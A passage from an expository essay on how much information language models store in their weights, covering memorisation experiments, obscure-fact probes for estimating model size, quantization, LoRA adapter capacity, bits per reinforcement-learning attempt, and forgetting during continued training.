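Banaei and colleagues inserted some research papers up to 32 times. The saving grew nearly in proportion to the number of exposures, from 0.033 bits per token after one to 0.23 after eight and 1.05 after 32. With about 1% false alarms, their test detected 79% of the papers after eight exposures and 6% after one, though there were only about a hundred pairs at each level. If the saving kept growing at this rate, it would reach 2.5 bits per token after about 76 exposures, but this is a rough extrapolation because the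 growth must slow as the codelength approaches zero. A famous novel could easily occur that often in web data, counting both full copies and quotations.

A larger model can memorise more because it has more bits available for each text. In Cooper and colleagues' 2025 tests, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of the nonfiction book *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and the 8-billion-parameter version had memorised much less. But the two large Llama models in the table are almost the same size, and one had memorised 91% of Harry Potter and the other 25%. Capacity can't explain that difference, which is probably due to the training text and how often the book appeared in it.

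### Why storing single examples can help

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) gives a reason why memorising training text often helps a model do well on new text. Many kinds of data have a long tail of cases that are individually rare but common in total. A learner that has seen such a case only once can't tell whether it is a fluke or the first of several, and if it discards the case, it will get any later ones wrong.

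If a training set draws a million times at random from a million unrelated, equally likely facts, about 37% of the facts will appear exactly once, 26% more than once and 37% not at all. A learner that stores every fact in the training set can answer 63% of future questions about the million facts, while one that stores just the facts that appear more than once can answer only 26%.

Gavin Brown and colleagues took the argument further in *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2021). They constructed tasks in which any sufficiently accurate learner has to keep almost all the information in many of its training examples, including details that turn out to be irrelevant, because it cannot determine during training which details will matter.

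Neither result implies that language models should memorise as much as possible. Brown and colleagues proved theirs for specially constructed tasks. Feldman's theory concerns classifiers, which attach a label to an input, and Morris and colleagues point out that his definition of memorisation covers the link between input and label, not the content of the input. His theory also assumes that the model has room to memorise, whereas in a language model rare facts compete for capacity with more widely useful patterns, as they did in Gu and colleagues' mixtures of biographies and web text.

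## Signs of capacity in released models

Researchers have measured capacity by training networks until they could store no more information. Nobody outside a company can run that test on its commercial models, so the evidence on released models is less direct. It comes mainly from asking the models obscure questions and from rounding their weights to see what they lose.

### Questions in seven tiers of obscurity

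In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li of Pine AI estimates a model's parameter count from the number of obscure facts it knows. The test has 1,400 questions, such as when a museum was founded or what a little-cited computer scientist works on. Reasoning doesn't help with these, so a model that hasn't stored the answer can only guess.

Bojie Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200, using six "landmark" models of increasing size. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, and the last tier holds the questions that all six got wrong. The table also gives the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from a tenfold increase in parameters.

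| Tier | Landmark | Parameters | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | none | – | 2.2 |

Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, overall accuracy rises by 15.9 points for every tenfold increase in size. The logarithm of model size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores, so the fitted line can be used to estimate a model's size from its score. When Bojie Li predicted each model's size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of 2. The 90% error band extends by a factor of about 3.2 in both directions, which puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5, estimated at 4.7 trillion parameters, between about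 1.5 and 15 trillion.

For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicts the score better than the number active for each token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that such models store facts in nearly all their weights. The contrast is probably weaker than it looks, because most of these models have similar active counts, between about 10 and 40 billion, which automatically lowers the R² for active parameters, as Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) point out in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. In an earlier version of the data, the typical error in estimating size was only 13% larger for active parameters than for total parameters.

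The two also found that the first version's code set negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 to 1.5 trillion parameters, a figure they don't trust either. Bojie Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper and code in about four days, and listed other scoring choices that gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion. The revised version, which has the figures above, no longer penalises wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) instead estimates size from models' memory of popular texts, but gives only a minimum for mixture-of-experts models.

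### Why the curve is logarithmic

In controlled experiments, the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its number of parameters. A test score that rises with the logarithm of model size is consistent with this, because the logarithmic growth results from how the test samples facts.

Suppose models store the most frequently mentioned facts first, and a model with ten times the parameters stores ten times as many facts. On a test that samples all facts at random, the larger model would get ten times as many questions right. If the test instead has equal numbers of questions about the 1,000th to 10,000th most mentioned facts, the 10,000th to 100,000th, and so on, each tenfold increase in storage would let the model answer one more of these groups, raising its score by the same number of points each time.

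The tiers work in much the same way. From the first landmark to the fifth, model size grows 2,000-fold, or 3.3 factors of ten. Over that range, a model gains four of the seven tiers, or 57 points, which is about 17 points per tenfold increase in size. The measured slope is close to this, at 15.9, so the logarithmic shape comes largely from the spacing of the landmarks and would appear under many different laws of storage. The good fit does show that, across models from 19 developers, larger models generally reach higher tiers.

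Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar pattern with scholarly references. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and checked the answers against databases. For the 16 models that don't use a mixture of experts, the number of parameters and the number of papers on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy.

Their explanation is that facts overlap in the weights, as in an associative memory, and a model recalls a fact only when its signal is stronger than the noise from all the other facts. Frequent mention strengthens the signal, and more parameters reduce the noise. In this account, a model can fail on a rare fact even though its weights hold some information about it. Smith and colleagues note that their data fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

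### What else moves the score

Refusals have a large effect on estimates of model size. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Bojie Li's questions, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, refusals rose from 15% of the questions to 85%. The test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so this increase appears as a more than twentyfold reduction in estimated size.

Test scores also depend on the training data, because a model can learn only what its text contains. For well-known places and institutions, models got the name right in 73% of cases but the founding year in only 47%. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge without giving the year it opened. The same weights would have scored higher on a test with more questions about names.

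Reasoning before answering can also raise the score, though it adds no information to the weights. It raised the score of the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro by 17.3 points, while the average gain over 30 models was 2.3 points.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured this difference between storage and recall directly. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. If the model could usually supply the fact, they counted it as stored. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Yet when the models answered without reasoning first, they failed to answer reworded or reversed questions consistently for 25 to 33% of the facts. Popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage but often by more than 25 in recall. The surrounding text may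 have helped the models guess some answers, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. Even so, a model's wrong answer to an obscure question is poor evidence that the fact isn't in its weights.

A score also doesn't measure how many bits a model stores. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 carries about 9 bits, so 1,400 such answers would carry about 12,600 bits, which 6,300 parameters could hold at 2 bits each. The estimates in the trillions rest entirely on comparisons with other models, and nobody knows how full those are. Some evidently could have stored more of these facts. Llama 3.1 70B scored like a typical model at least 3.5 times its size, so most other models of its size must have either had room left or used it for something else.

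### No measurable gain at a fixed size

On many tests, small models now match much larger ones from a few years ago. Bojie Li cites an estimate, known as the Densing Law, that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, open models of a given size gained about 2 points a month.

Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, knowledge of obscure facts hardly changed at a fixed model size. The gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Sturb and LawrenceC tested this result on the first version of the data, adjusting separately for developers and for model families, and it held each time. There could still be slow progress. At the top of the interval, a year's improvement would equal making a model 1.8 times as large, compared with about 11 times under the Densing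 Law.

Bojie Li concludes that factual knowledge doesn't compress from one generation of models to the next. A model can replace many worked examples with a better method, but it can't derive the year a particular museum opened, so its weights must store that year. This argument sets a minimum on the space facts need, but it explains the lack of progress only if the models were already short of space. Allen-Zhu and Li's source labels increased the number of useful facts in a model tenfold without adding parameters, so better training can add many facts while a model still has room.

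The flat trend is therefore weak evidence that released models have little room left for rare facts. But newer training text may mention these facts no more often than older text did, and developers may have focused on reasoning instead. If newer open models also refuse more often, the refusals would hide some of the improvement.

### How far the weights can be rounded

Engineers routinely round the weights of finished models to save memory, a process called quantization. A 4-bit weight can take one of 16 values, and a 2-bit weight can take one of four. *Beyond 4 bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods lose almost no performance at 4 bits. At 2 bits, rounding each weight separately after training left the models tested in the paper doing no better than guessing.

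A codebook works better than rounding each weight alone because it wastes fewer bits. The method divides the weights into short groups and replaces each group with the closest entry in a shared table. Sukthanker and colleagues used it on Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, and then briefly trained the table to recover some of the lost performance. At 2 bits per weight, the model averaged 63.8% on seven question-answering tests, down from 71.0% before compression. But it kept only about half its original score on tasks such as writing code. A larger mixture-of-experts model kept nearly all of its score on such tasks.

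The counting bound limits a file with 2 bits per weight to 2 bits of information per parameter, so all the knowledge left in the compressed Phi-4-mini must fit within that limit. Similarly, nearly everything these tests measure in a 16-bit model must fit into 4 bits per parameter. Both results are consistent with the capacity estimates of 2 to 4 bits, but they would also be true of a model that stored almost no information.

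The tests may also miss much of what rounding destroys. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded most weights of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits and found that average accuracy on six tests fell by only 0.43 points. But the model's most likely next token changed at 8 to 13% of positions, and its codelength rose by about 0.03 to 0.06 bits per token. That increase is at least as large as the saving Banaei and colleagues measured after a model had read a document once, so rounding could erase what a model retains from a single reading without affecting ordinary test scores.

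*Bits and Memories* (2026) reports that models' ability to reproduce memorised text survived rounding their weights to 8 bits. At 4 bits it fell, and it fell faster than their general ability. But a single wrong token spoils an exact copy, so a large drop in copying may reflect a small loss of information.

### Longer training and rounding damage

If a model's weights are nearly full, more of their digits should matter, so rounding them should do more harm. Rounding to 4 bits badly damaged Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which had been filled with invented facts. Damage from rounding might therefore indicate how full a released model is.

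Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found a pattern that fits this idea. They trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then rounded the weights. The increase in loss roughly followed

added loss = C × (D / N)^γ × e^(−P / c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits left per weight, and C, γ and c are positive constants fitted to the results. More tokens per parameter meant more damage, and at very low precision, extra training could even make the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training may compress more information into the weights, so that disturbing them costs more. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports the same tendency, with more damage in smaller models and in those trained for longer.

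Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) later found evidence for a different cause, the drop in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and usually falls towards the end of training. Their paper, *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, followed released models of up to 32 billion parameters through training on as many as 15 trillion tokens. In the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the damage from rounding the weights rose early on, stayed nearly constant for trillions of tokens, and jumped when the learning rate fell.

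They then trained a model with 160 million parameters on different amounts of text, from about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. After the learning rate had fallen, rounding did about the same damage in every case. With the schedule Kumar and colleagues had used, in which the learning rate falls gradually over the whole run, the damage again grew with the amount of text, but with a constant rate and a late drop it grew more slowly or not at all.

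This comparison doesn't rule out fullness as the cause. Even 10 billion tokens carry far more information than 160 million parameters can hold, so all the models may have been equally full. Fullness is a harder explanation for other results. Models with nearly the same loss suffered different amounts of damage depending on their learning rate, and averaging the weights from several points in training reduced the damage. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suggest that a low learning rate lets training settle where the loss rises steeply in many directions, so that any small change to the weights does more harm.

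Chen and colleagues found another reason why rounding damage is an unreliable gauge. They compared the trained Qwen3-32B with a copy whose weights were random and therefore held no information about any text. Rounding changed the weights about equally in both, but the resulting error in the last layer was 5.5 times as large in the random network. In the trained network, the error each layer adds tends to partly cancel the error it receives. Training thus made the network more tolerant of rounding while adding information to it.

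The effect of rounding also depends on the task. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning is the ability most sensitive to precision, perhaps because small errors build up over many steps. Recall of facts depends more than other abilities on the sample of text engineers use to adjust the rounding. A rounded model may therefore do worse on a test even if it still stores the relevant facts.

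### Spare capacity remains unmeasured

No one has published a measurement of a frontier model's spare capacity. A direct test would repeat the random-sequence measurement on a copy of the model, mixing in enough earlier training data to preserve what the model had already learned. The test would also have to detect the loss of rare facts and weakly learned information, which ordinary benchmarks miss.

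## How much information fine-tuning and reinforcement learning write

How soon continued learning would use up a model's spare capacity depends on the size of that capacity and on how many bits each update writes. An update can write far fewer bits than the training text contains. A model trained to predict every word of a conversation has much more to store than one that learns only whether the user was satisfied at the end.

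### Low-rank adapters

Developers often adapt a finished model without touching its original weights. The most common method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + (a/r) × BA

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B is d_out by r and A is r by d_in, where r is called the rank. The scale a is fixed. Training changes only A and B, which together contain r × (d_in + d_out) numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, a rank-16 update has 131,072 parameters, less than 1% as many. B starts at zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original until training begins.

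The trained matrices form an adapter, a small file that works only with the base model it was trained with. One server can hold many adapters for the same model, so a company could in principle give every customer a separate one. Adapters also make it easier to measure how much information training writes, because all of it has to be in a small, known number of parameters.

### What an adapter can hold

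Tan and colleagues trained adapters on random sequences until the amount stored levelled off, as Morris and colleagues had done with whole networks. The table gives their results for a base network of 2.2 million parameters after 256,000 training steps. "MLP" means the feed-forward layers.

| Trained part | Trainable parameters | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
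| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| 190 vectors placed before the input | 36,000 | 0.19 |

A large adapter stores nearly as much information per parameter as the whole network does. Small adapters store less per parameter. Raising the rank from 1 to 16, which multiplies the number of adapter parameters by 16, increased total storage about 23-fold.

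How much an adapter stores also depends on where its parameters sit in the network. With about 37,000 parameters each, the MLP adapter stored one and a half times as much as the attention adapter. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the MLP adapter stored more than four times as much per parameter (2.27 bits against 0.53), though the attention adapter was sensitive to the learning rate and might do better with other settings. An MLP adapter directly changes the internal state at the position where the network makes a prediction, while an attention adapter works through averages over earlier positions. *LoRA Without Regret*, written by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, reports the same ranking for ordinary instruction data, where an attention adapter with 250 million parameters learned less than an MLP adapter with 240 million.

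The frozen network can also limit how much an adapter stores. A rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on a base with random weights, compared with 2.80 on a base trained on Wikipedia. The difference arose because the random network's output scores were too small, not because it lacked knowledge. A language model turns a score for each token into a probability, and with such small scores no token could get a probability above about 2%. The adapter could therefore store at most about half of the 11 bits in each random token. When Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number that multiplied all the scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random base and 2.96 on the Wikipedia base. Pretraining thus gives an adapter no extra room for random content.

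Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the amount was still rising when training stopped. Tan and colleagues use the lower figure to estimate what a practical adapter could hold. A rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters, so its capacity is about

40 million × 2 = 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes

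At 2.5 bits per token, that would be enough to store the exact text of about 320 novels of 100,000 tokens each. But it is less than 1% of what the whole model could hold at the same density, so a model that stored everything it newly learned in one adapter would run out of room far sooner than one that could change all its weights.

Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on instruction and reasoning data, using adapters with ranks from 1 to 512. At first, all the adapters improved at the same pace as full fine-tuning. The smaller ones then fell behind, starting with the lowest ranks, possibly because they were running out of capacity. They kept improving, but more slowly, so there may be no clear sign that an adapter is nearly full.

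### How much of the room a task uses

Fine-tuning on a real task is rarely designed to fill an adapter. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), adapters on Qwen3.5-2B learned to recognise which identifiers, such as ISBNs, belonged to a given set. They stored about 0.17 bits per parameter at rank 4 and 0.27 at rank 2. Halving the rank halved the number of parameters but reduced the total stored by only about a fifth, which suggests that the larger adapters had room left.

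David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, compressed trained adapters to find the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement on unseen examples. For Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on maths problems, this file took 0.41 bits per adapter parameter, or about 2 megabytes in total. Increasing the number of different examples from 2,000 to 32,000, with the number of training steps fixed, made the file larger. Training on the same examples for 16 times as many updates made it smaller.

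These file sizes only loosely indicate how much information training wrote. The same maths data needed 1.03 bits per parameter on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a close relative of the first model. When David and colleagues taught models made-up rules carrying from 4 to 512 bits, the file size didn't track the number of bits. Part of an update may even be harmful. David and colleagues trained one adapter on maths questions paired with explanations of other questions, which cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 77.6% to 23.7%. Crudely compressing that adapter then raised accuracy to 82.9%.

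### The same adapter under two training methods

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. One widely used version, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question, then makes those that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

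Tan and colleagues used both methods to train the same kind of 2.2-million-parameter adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions. GRPO sampled eight answers per question and gave each a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. The base model got 77% of unseen sums right. Both methods raised this to about 94%, so the amounts of information they stored can be compared.

Supervised fine-tuning saved 215 more bits on the training sums than on unseen ones, and GRPO saved 113 more. Some of this difference could be chance, so Tan and colleagues also trained adapters on other additions and scored them on the same two sets. The differences were then 22 bits for supervised fine-tuning and 55 for GRPO. With these subtracted, supervised fine-tuning had stored about 193 bits about its training examples and GRPO about 57, roughly a third as much. Both amounts are a tiny fraction of the millions of bits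 the adapter could hold.

The second experiment was about facts that the model couldn't work out. The adapters learned to find a field in a personnel record, and the researchers mixed in questions about secret codes whose answers appeared only as training targets. Supervised fine-tuning stored an average of 92% of the 6.6 bits in a two-digit code. For eight-digit codes, which carry 26.4 bits, the amount depended on repetition:

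| Appearances in the training set | Bits stored out of 26.4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 |
| 16 | 23.8 |

The adapter passed through the data three times, so even the first row represents three exposures.

GRPO stored none of the bits of either kind of code. It never sampled a correct eight-digit code, so it never received a reward for one. For each two-digit code that appeared 64 times, it made 1,536 attempts and got between 0 and 10 right. The average codelength of these codes fell from 9.1 to 8.9 bits, still above the 6.6 bits of a uniform guess, so the formula counts nothing as stored. The model did learn slightly, and it learned more about the codes it had happened to guess more often.

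So GRPO can store content that the model already tends to produce. In the addition task, most attempts were correct, and each rewarded attempt contained the whole answer. GRPO is unlikely to store a customer's account number, because the model would almost never guess it.

### At most one bit per attempt

A limit on what a yes-or-no reward can teach follows from the entropy formula. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning the outcome provides on average

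H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is a half, and falls towards zero when success is almost certain or almost impossible.

The rest of the update comes from the model itself. In policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, the update is a direction in the space of weights multiplied by a number that depends on the reward. The training program computes the direction from the model's weights and the model's attempt, so only the multiplier adds information about which answers earn a reward. One attempt can therefore convey at most H(p) bits of that information, however long it is and however many weights change.

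In *bits per sample*, Dwarkesh Patel compares a yes-or-no reward with being shown the correct answer, which provides −log₂ p bits, where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. If that chance is 1 in 1,024, the answer provides 10 bits and the reward only about 0.011 on average. At even odds, each provides 1 bit.

The limit applies to the average. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that one label can settle many bits of uncertainty about a rule. If 1,024 rules are equally likely and one label rules out all but one, it settles 10 bits. But a yes-or-no label that only one rule predicts has a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring, so the average over both outcomes is again about 0.011 bits.

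The limit alone doesn't explain why GRPO failed to store the two-digit codes, because GRPO used very little of the information available to it. At a codelength of 9.1 bits, each attempt could provide about 0.02 bits, so 1,536 attempts could have provided about 30 bits, several times what a code contains.

The limit also covers only information about what earns a reward. An update can make the exact wording of a successful attempt more probable, including parts the model chose at random. That could take up space in the weights too, although random variation tends to cancel out over many attempts.

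### Small adapters for reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines Lab used the limit to predict that reinforcement learning would need only very small adapters. In one experiment, the lab trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters, which can store 6 million bits at 2 bits each. The adapter did as well as full fine-tuning, as predicted.

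They made the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason at length from rewards alone. It trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of 5.3 million attempts. At one bit per attempt, everything it learned from the rewards would fit into about 0.7 megabytes.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further, with a method that can train as little as a single number. Fixed random matrices spread that number's effect across the model's layers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training just one number with reinforcement learning improved performance on GSM8K by 4%. Thirteen numbers take up 208 bits at 16-bit precision, so by the counting bound the update can't contain more information than that. Training 13 numbers raised accuracy from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning, but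 only to 83% with supervised fine-tuning. With 120 numbers, accuracy reached 95% with reinforcement learning and 84% with supervised fine-tuning.

Some of this gain may have little to do with arithmetic. Another table in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* gives the same model a starting score of 88.2%, taken from earlier work, so the 76% may partly reflect how the model presented its answers. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems. On six maths tests, most of them harder, training 196 numbers, which hold at most 3,136 bits, raised the average score from 40.3% to 53.2%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%, so the 196 numbers produced 87% of the full gain.

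Such a small update must mostly redirect abilities the model already had. Beren Millidge argues in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that reinforcement learning provides few bits but nearly all of them concern the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to any particular task. He adds that reinforcement learning works only when the desired behaviour is a few bits away from what the model already does, and that rewards alone could not teach a model a language from scratch. The number of bits written determines how fast the weights fill, but it is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour changes.

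### When the feedback contains more than one bit

A reward with B possible levels can provide up to log₂ B bits, so a five-star rating provides at most about 2.3 bits. A 32-bit reward could in theory provide 32, though a model could probably use only a few of them. Thinking Machines Lab also notes that the limit of about one bit is specific to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that trains the model to predict what happens after its actions, such as the output of a program it has run, could learn much more from each attempt.

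Distillation also avoids the limit. It trains a model to match a teacher's predictions, so every token supplies a target, often a probability for each word in the vocabulary. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains that in reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model that gives a wrong answer learns that it was wrong but not where the mistake occurred.

Some methods for learning from users train a model on its own predictions. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), the model recomputes its predictions for an earlier reply, this time with the user's next message in its context. The new predictions are often better, and training moves the original ones towards them. This gives a target for every token without anyone labelling the data.

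The teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in having seen the user's message, so on average its detailed targets can add no more outside information than that message contains. A 30-token correction at 2.5 bits per token contains 75 bits, far more than a thumbs-down but far less than you might expect from the thousands of probabilities in the targets. A separate teacher whose weights hold information that the student's lack could add much more.

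Many messages will contribute less than this. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) observes that a message may give no reliable reason to change anything, or may call for several changes, each suited to different situations.

### Ord's three bits per token

In supervised training, the amount of information to store is at most the model's codelength for the dataset, which is the number of bits needed to encode the dataset using the model. Thinking Machines Lab puts this at around 1 bit per token for typical language-model datasets. Memorising such a dataset completely would take at most that many bits, and learning only what helps on new text would take fewer. The lab calls the size of this difference "an open question for future work".

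Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared pretraining with reinforcement learning in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimated that a token offers a model about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. To check this, he took GPT-4 to have about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ tokens of training text. He counted about 30 bits per parameter, which gives

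(10¹² × 30) ÷ 10¹³ = 3 bits of weights per token

The close match surprised him, since it would mean that the weights had just enough room for everything the text had to teach.

But 30 bits per parameter is roughly the size of a weight in a 32-bit file, and training stores far less than that. With the measured 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, the same calculation gives 0.2 to 0.36 bits per token, or about 7 to 12% of the information Ord thinks is available. So the two amounts don't match, and most of the information available in the text can't have stayed in the weights.

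The corrected figure is a model's capacity divided by the length of its training text, so it doesn't measure the rate at which training writes information either. It falls with longer training, to about 0.002 bits for Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. Training may also have written far more information than the weights still held at the end.

Ord's main argument depends less on this check. He assumes that training a model to reason takes at least 10,000 tokens per attempt, and that long tasks on a computer take a million or more. One bit per attempt is then at most 0.0001 bits per token for reasoning and 0.000001 for long tasks. Even 0.2 bits per token is 2,000 times the larger figure. Ord warns that such figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that bits differ in value, since those that encode the exact wording of a hasty online comment are of little use.

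### The missing measurement for conversations

No one has published a measurement of how many bits per token a model writes into its weights when it trains on ordinary user conversations, and the results above leave a wide range of possible values. If a conversation is 1,000 tokens long and ends in a yes-or-no rating, the rating alone provides at most 1 bit. Training on the text could store up to about 1,000 bits if the model memorised all of it. Banaei and colleagues measured a saving of 0.032 bits per token after a single exposure, which would come to 32 bits for this conversation, but most of their text came from research papers.

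The figure for conversations could be higher or lower. Many users ask for similar things, and a model needs few new bits to store a predictable request. Names, account numbers and private plans can't be predicted, but Tan and colleagues found that supervised training can store similarly unpredictable details, in their case secret codes, after a few repetitions.

Researchers could narrow the range with existing methods. Inserting one conversation from each of many matched pairs would reveal how much a model stores about particular conversations. To count the bits that also help on new ones, Donoway and colleagues propose the excess description length:

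EDL = total codelength of n examples, each measured just before the model trains on it − n × the final model's average codelength on unseen examples

Suppose a model trains on a million tokens of conversation. Its loss averages 2.40 bits per token the first time it reads them, and after training it averages 2.35 on conversations it has never seen. The difference is 0.05 bits per token, or 50,000 bits in total. This is the excess description length (EDL), which measures how much the model learned that helps it predict new conversations. EDL leaves out memorisation, and is zero for a model trained on random labels even if it memorises them all. An estimate of how fast the weights fill therefore needs both EDL and a measure of memorisation.

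## Does new learning push out old knowledge?

Training on new material can damage old knowledge in any model, but only a model with no spare capacity has to lose old knowledge to store something new. To distinguish these two causes of loss, an experiment has to protect old knowledge as well as possible. Any remaining loss then suggests a lack of capacity. Marek and colleagues ran such an experiment with English and Spanish.

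### English first, then Spanish

They trained two transformers with 6 million parameters each on English web text, one on about 120 million tokens (20 per parameter) and the other on about 100 billion (17,000 per parameter). They then trained both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing the models' earlier predictions.

The model with less English training learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The model with more English training kept its English under a strong penalty but learned less Spanish, and under a weak penalty it learned Spanish but lost English.

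Marek and colleagues also trained a small model on both languages at once, in various proportions, to see whether a better method could avoid this trade-off. They trained until the model stopped improving, but no mixture gave a low loss on both languages. The order of learning therefore can't be the whole cause, and this is good evidence that the model had run out of capacity.

Training on a lot of text doesn't by itself fill a model. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, 6 million parameters can hold about 22 million bits. At 2.5 bits per token, the 120 million tokens in the shorter training contain more than ten times that amount, yet the model trained on them still had room for Spanish. However, Marek and colleagues inferred how full a model was from its size, its loss and the length of its training, rather than measuring stored bits.

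They also varied size and training length separately. Each model trained on Spanish until it reached a target loss or had gone through the data 100 times. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the smallest and longest-trained models never reached the target. Among models that were equally good at English beforehand, the larger ones forgot less. Since the experiment measured average loss on ordinary text, the small models probably lacked room for grammar and vocabulary more than for individual facts.

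### Replay with text the model writes itself

The penalty compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before the new training:

total loss = loss on new text + λ × D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits per token needed to encode the frozen copy's text with the new model's predictions instead of the copy's own. If the copy gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and the new model gives it 0.4, encoding "Paris" takes one more bit. D is zero when the new model's predictions are the same as the copy's, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

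Computing D requires text similar to what the model learned from earlier. Developers may no longer have that text, but a language model can generate its own. Marek and colleagues gave the frozen copy only a start-of-document marker and sampled each token from its predicted probabilities. They compared the penalty with plain next-token training on the same replay text. On self-generated text, both methods push the weights in the same direction on average. The penalty gives steadier updates because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, while next-token training uses only the sampled one.

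The largest model trained from scratch had 205 million parameters and was trained on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages. It was then trained repeatedly on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Ordinary fine-tuning improved its mathematics but made it worse at predicting web pages. A LoRA adapter learned less and forgot more, so limiting the number of trainable parameters didn't protect old knowledge. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, and self-generated text worked as well as real training text.

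They also taught Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with about a billion parameters. Developers train chat models to answer users, so it was unclear whether one could still write general documents for replay. Given only the start marker, the model produced the title of a medical trial, a discussion of Cinderella and some Python code. Ordinary fine-tuning on about 200,000 Verilog examples lowered its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge, but accuracy hardly fell when they added the penalty on self-generated text.

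The penalty worked equally well on text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3. But plain next-token training on that text caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest this happened because the model had to learn an unfamiliar collection of text on top of Verilog. The penalty only trains the model to keep its predictions on that text unchanged.

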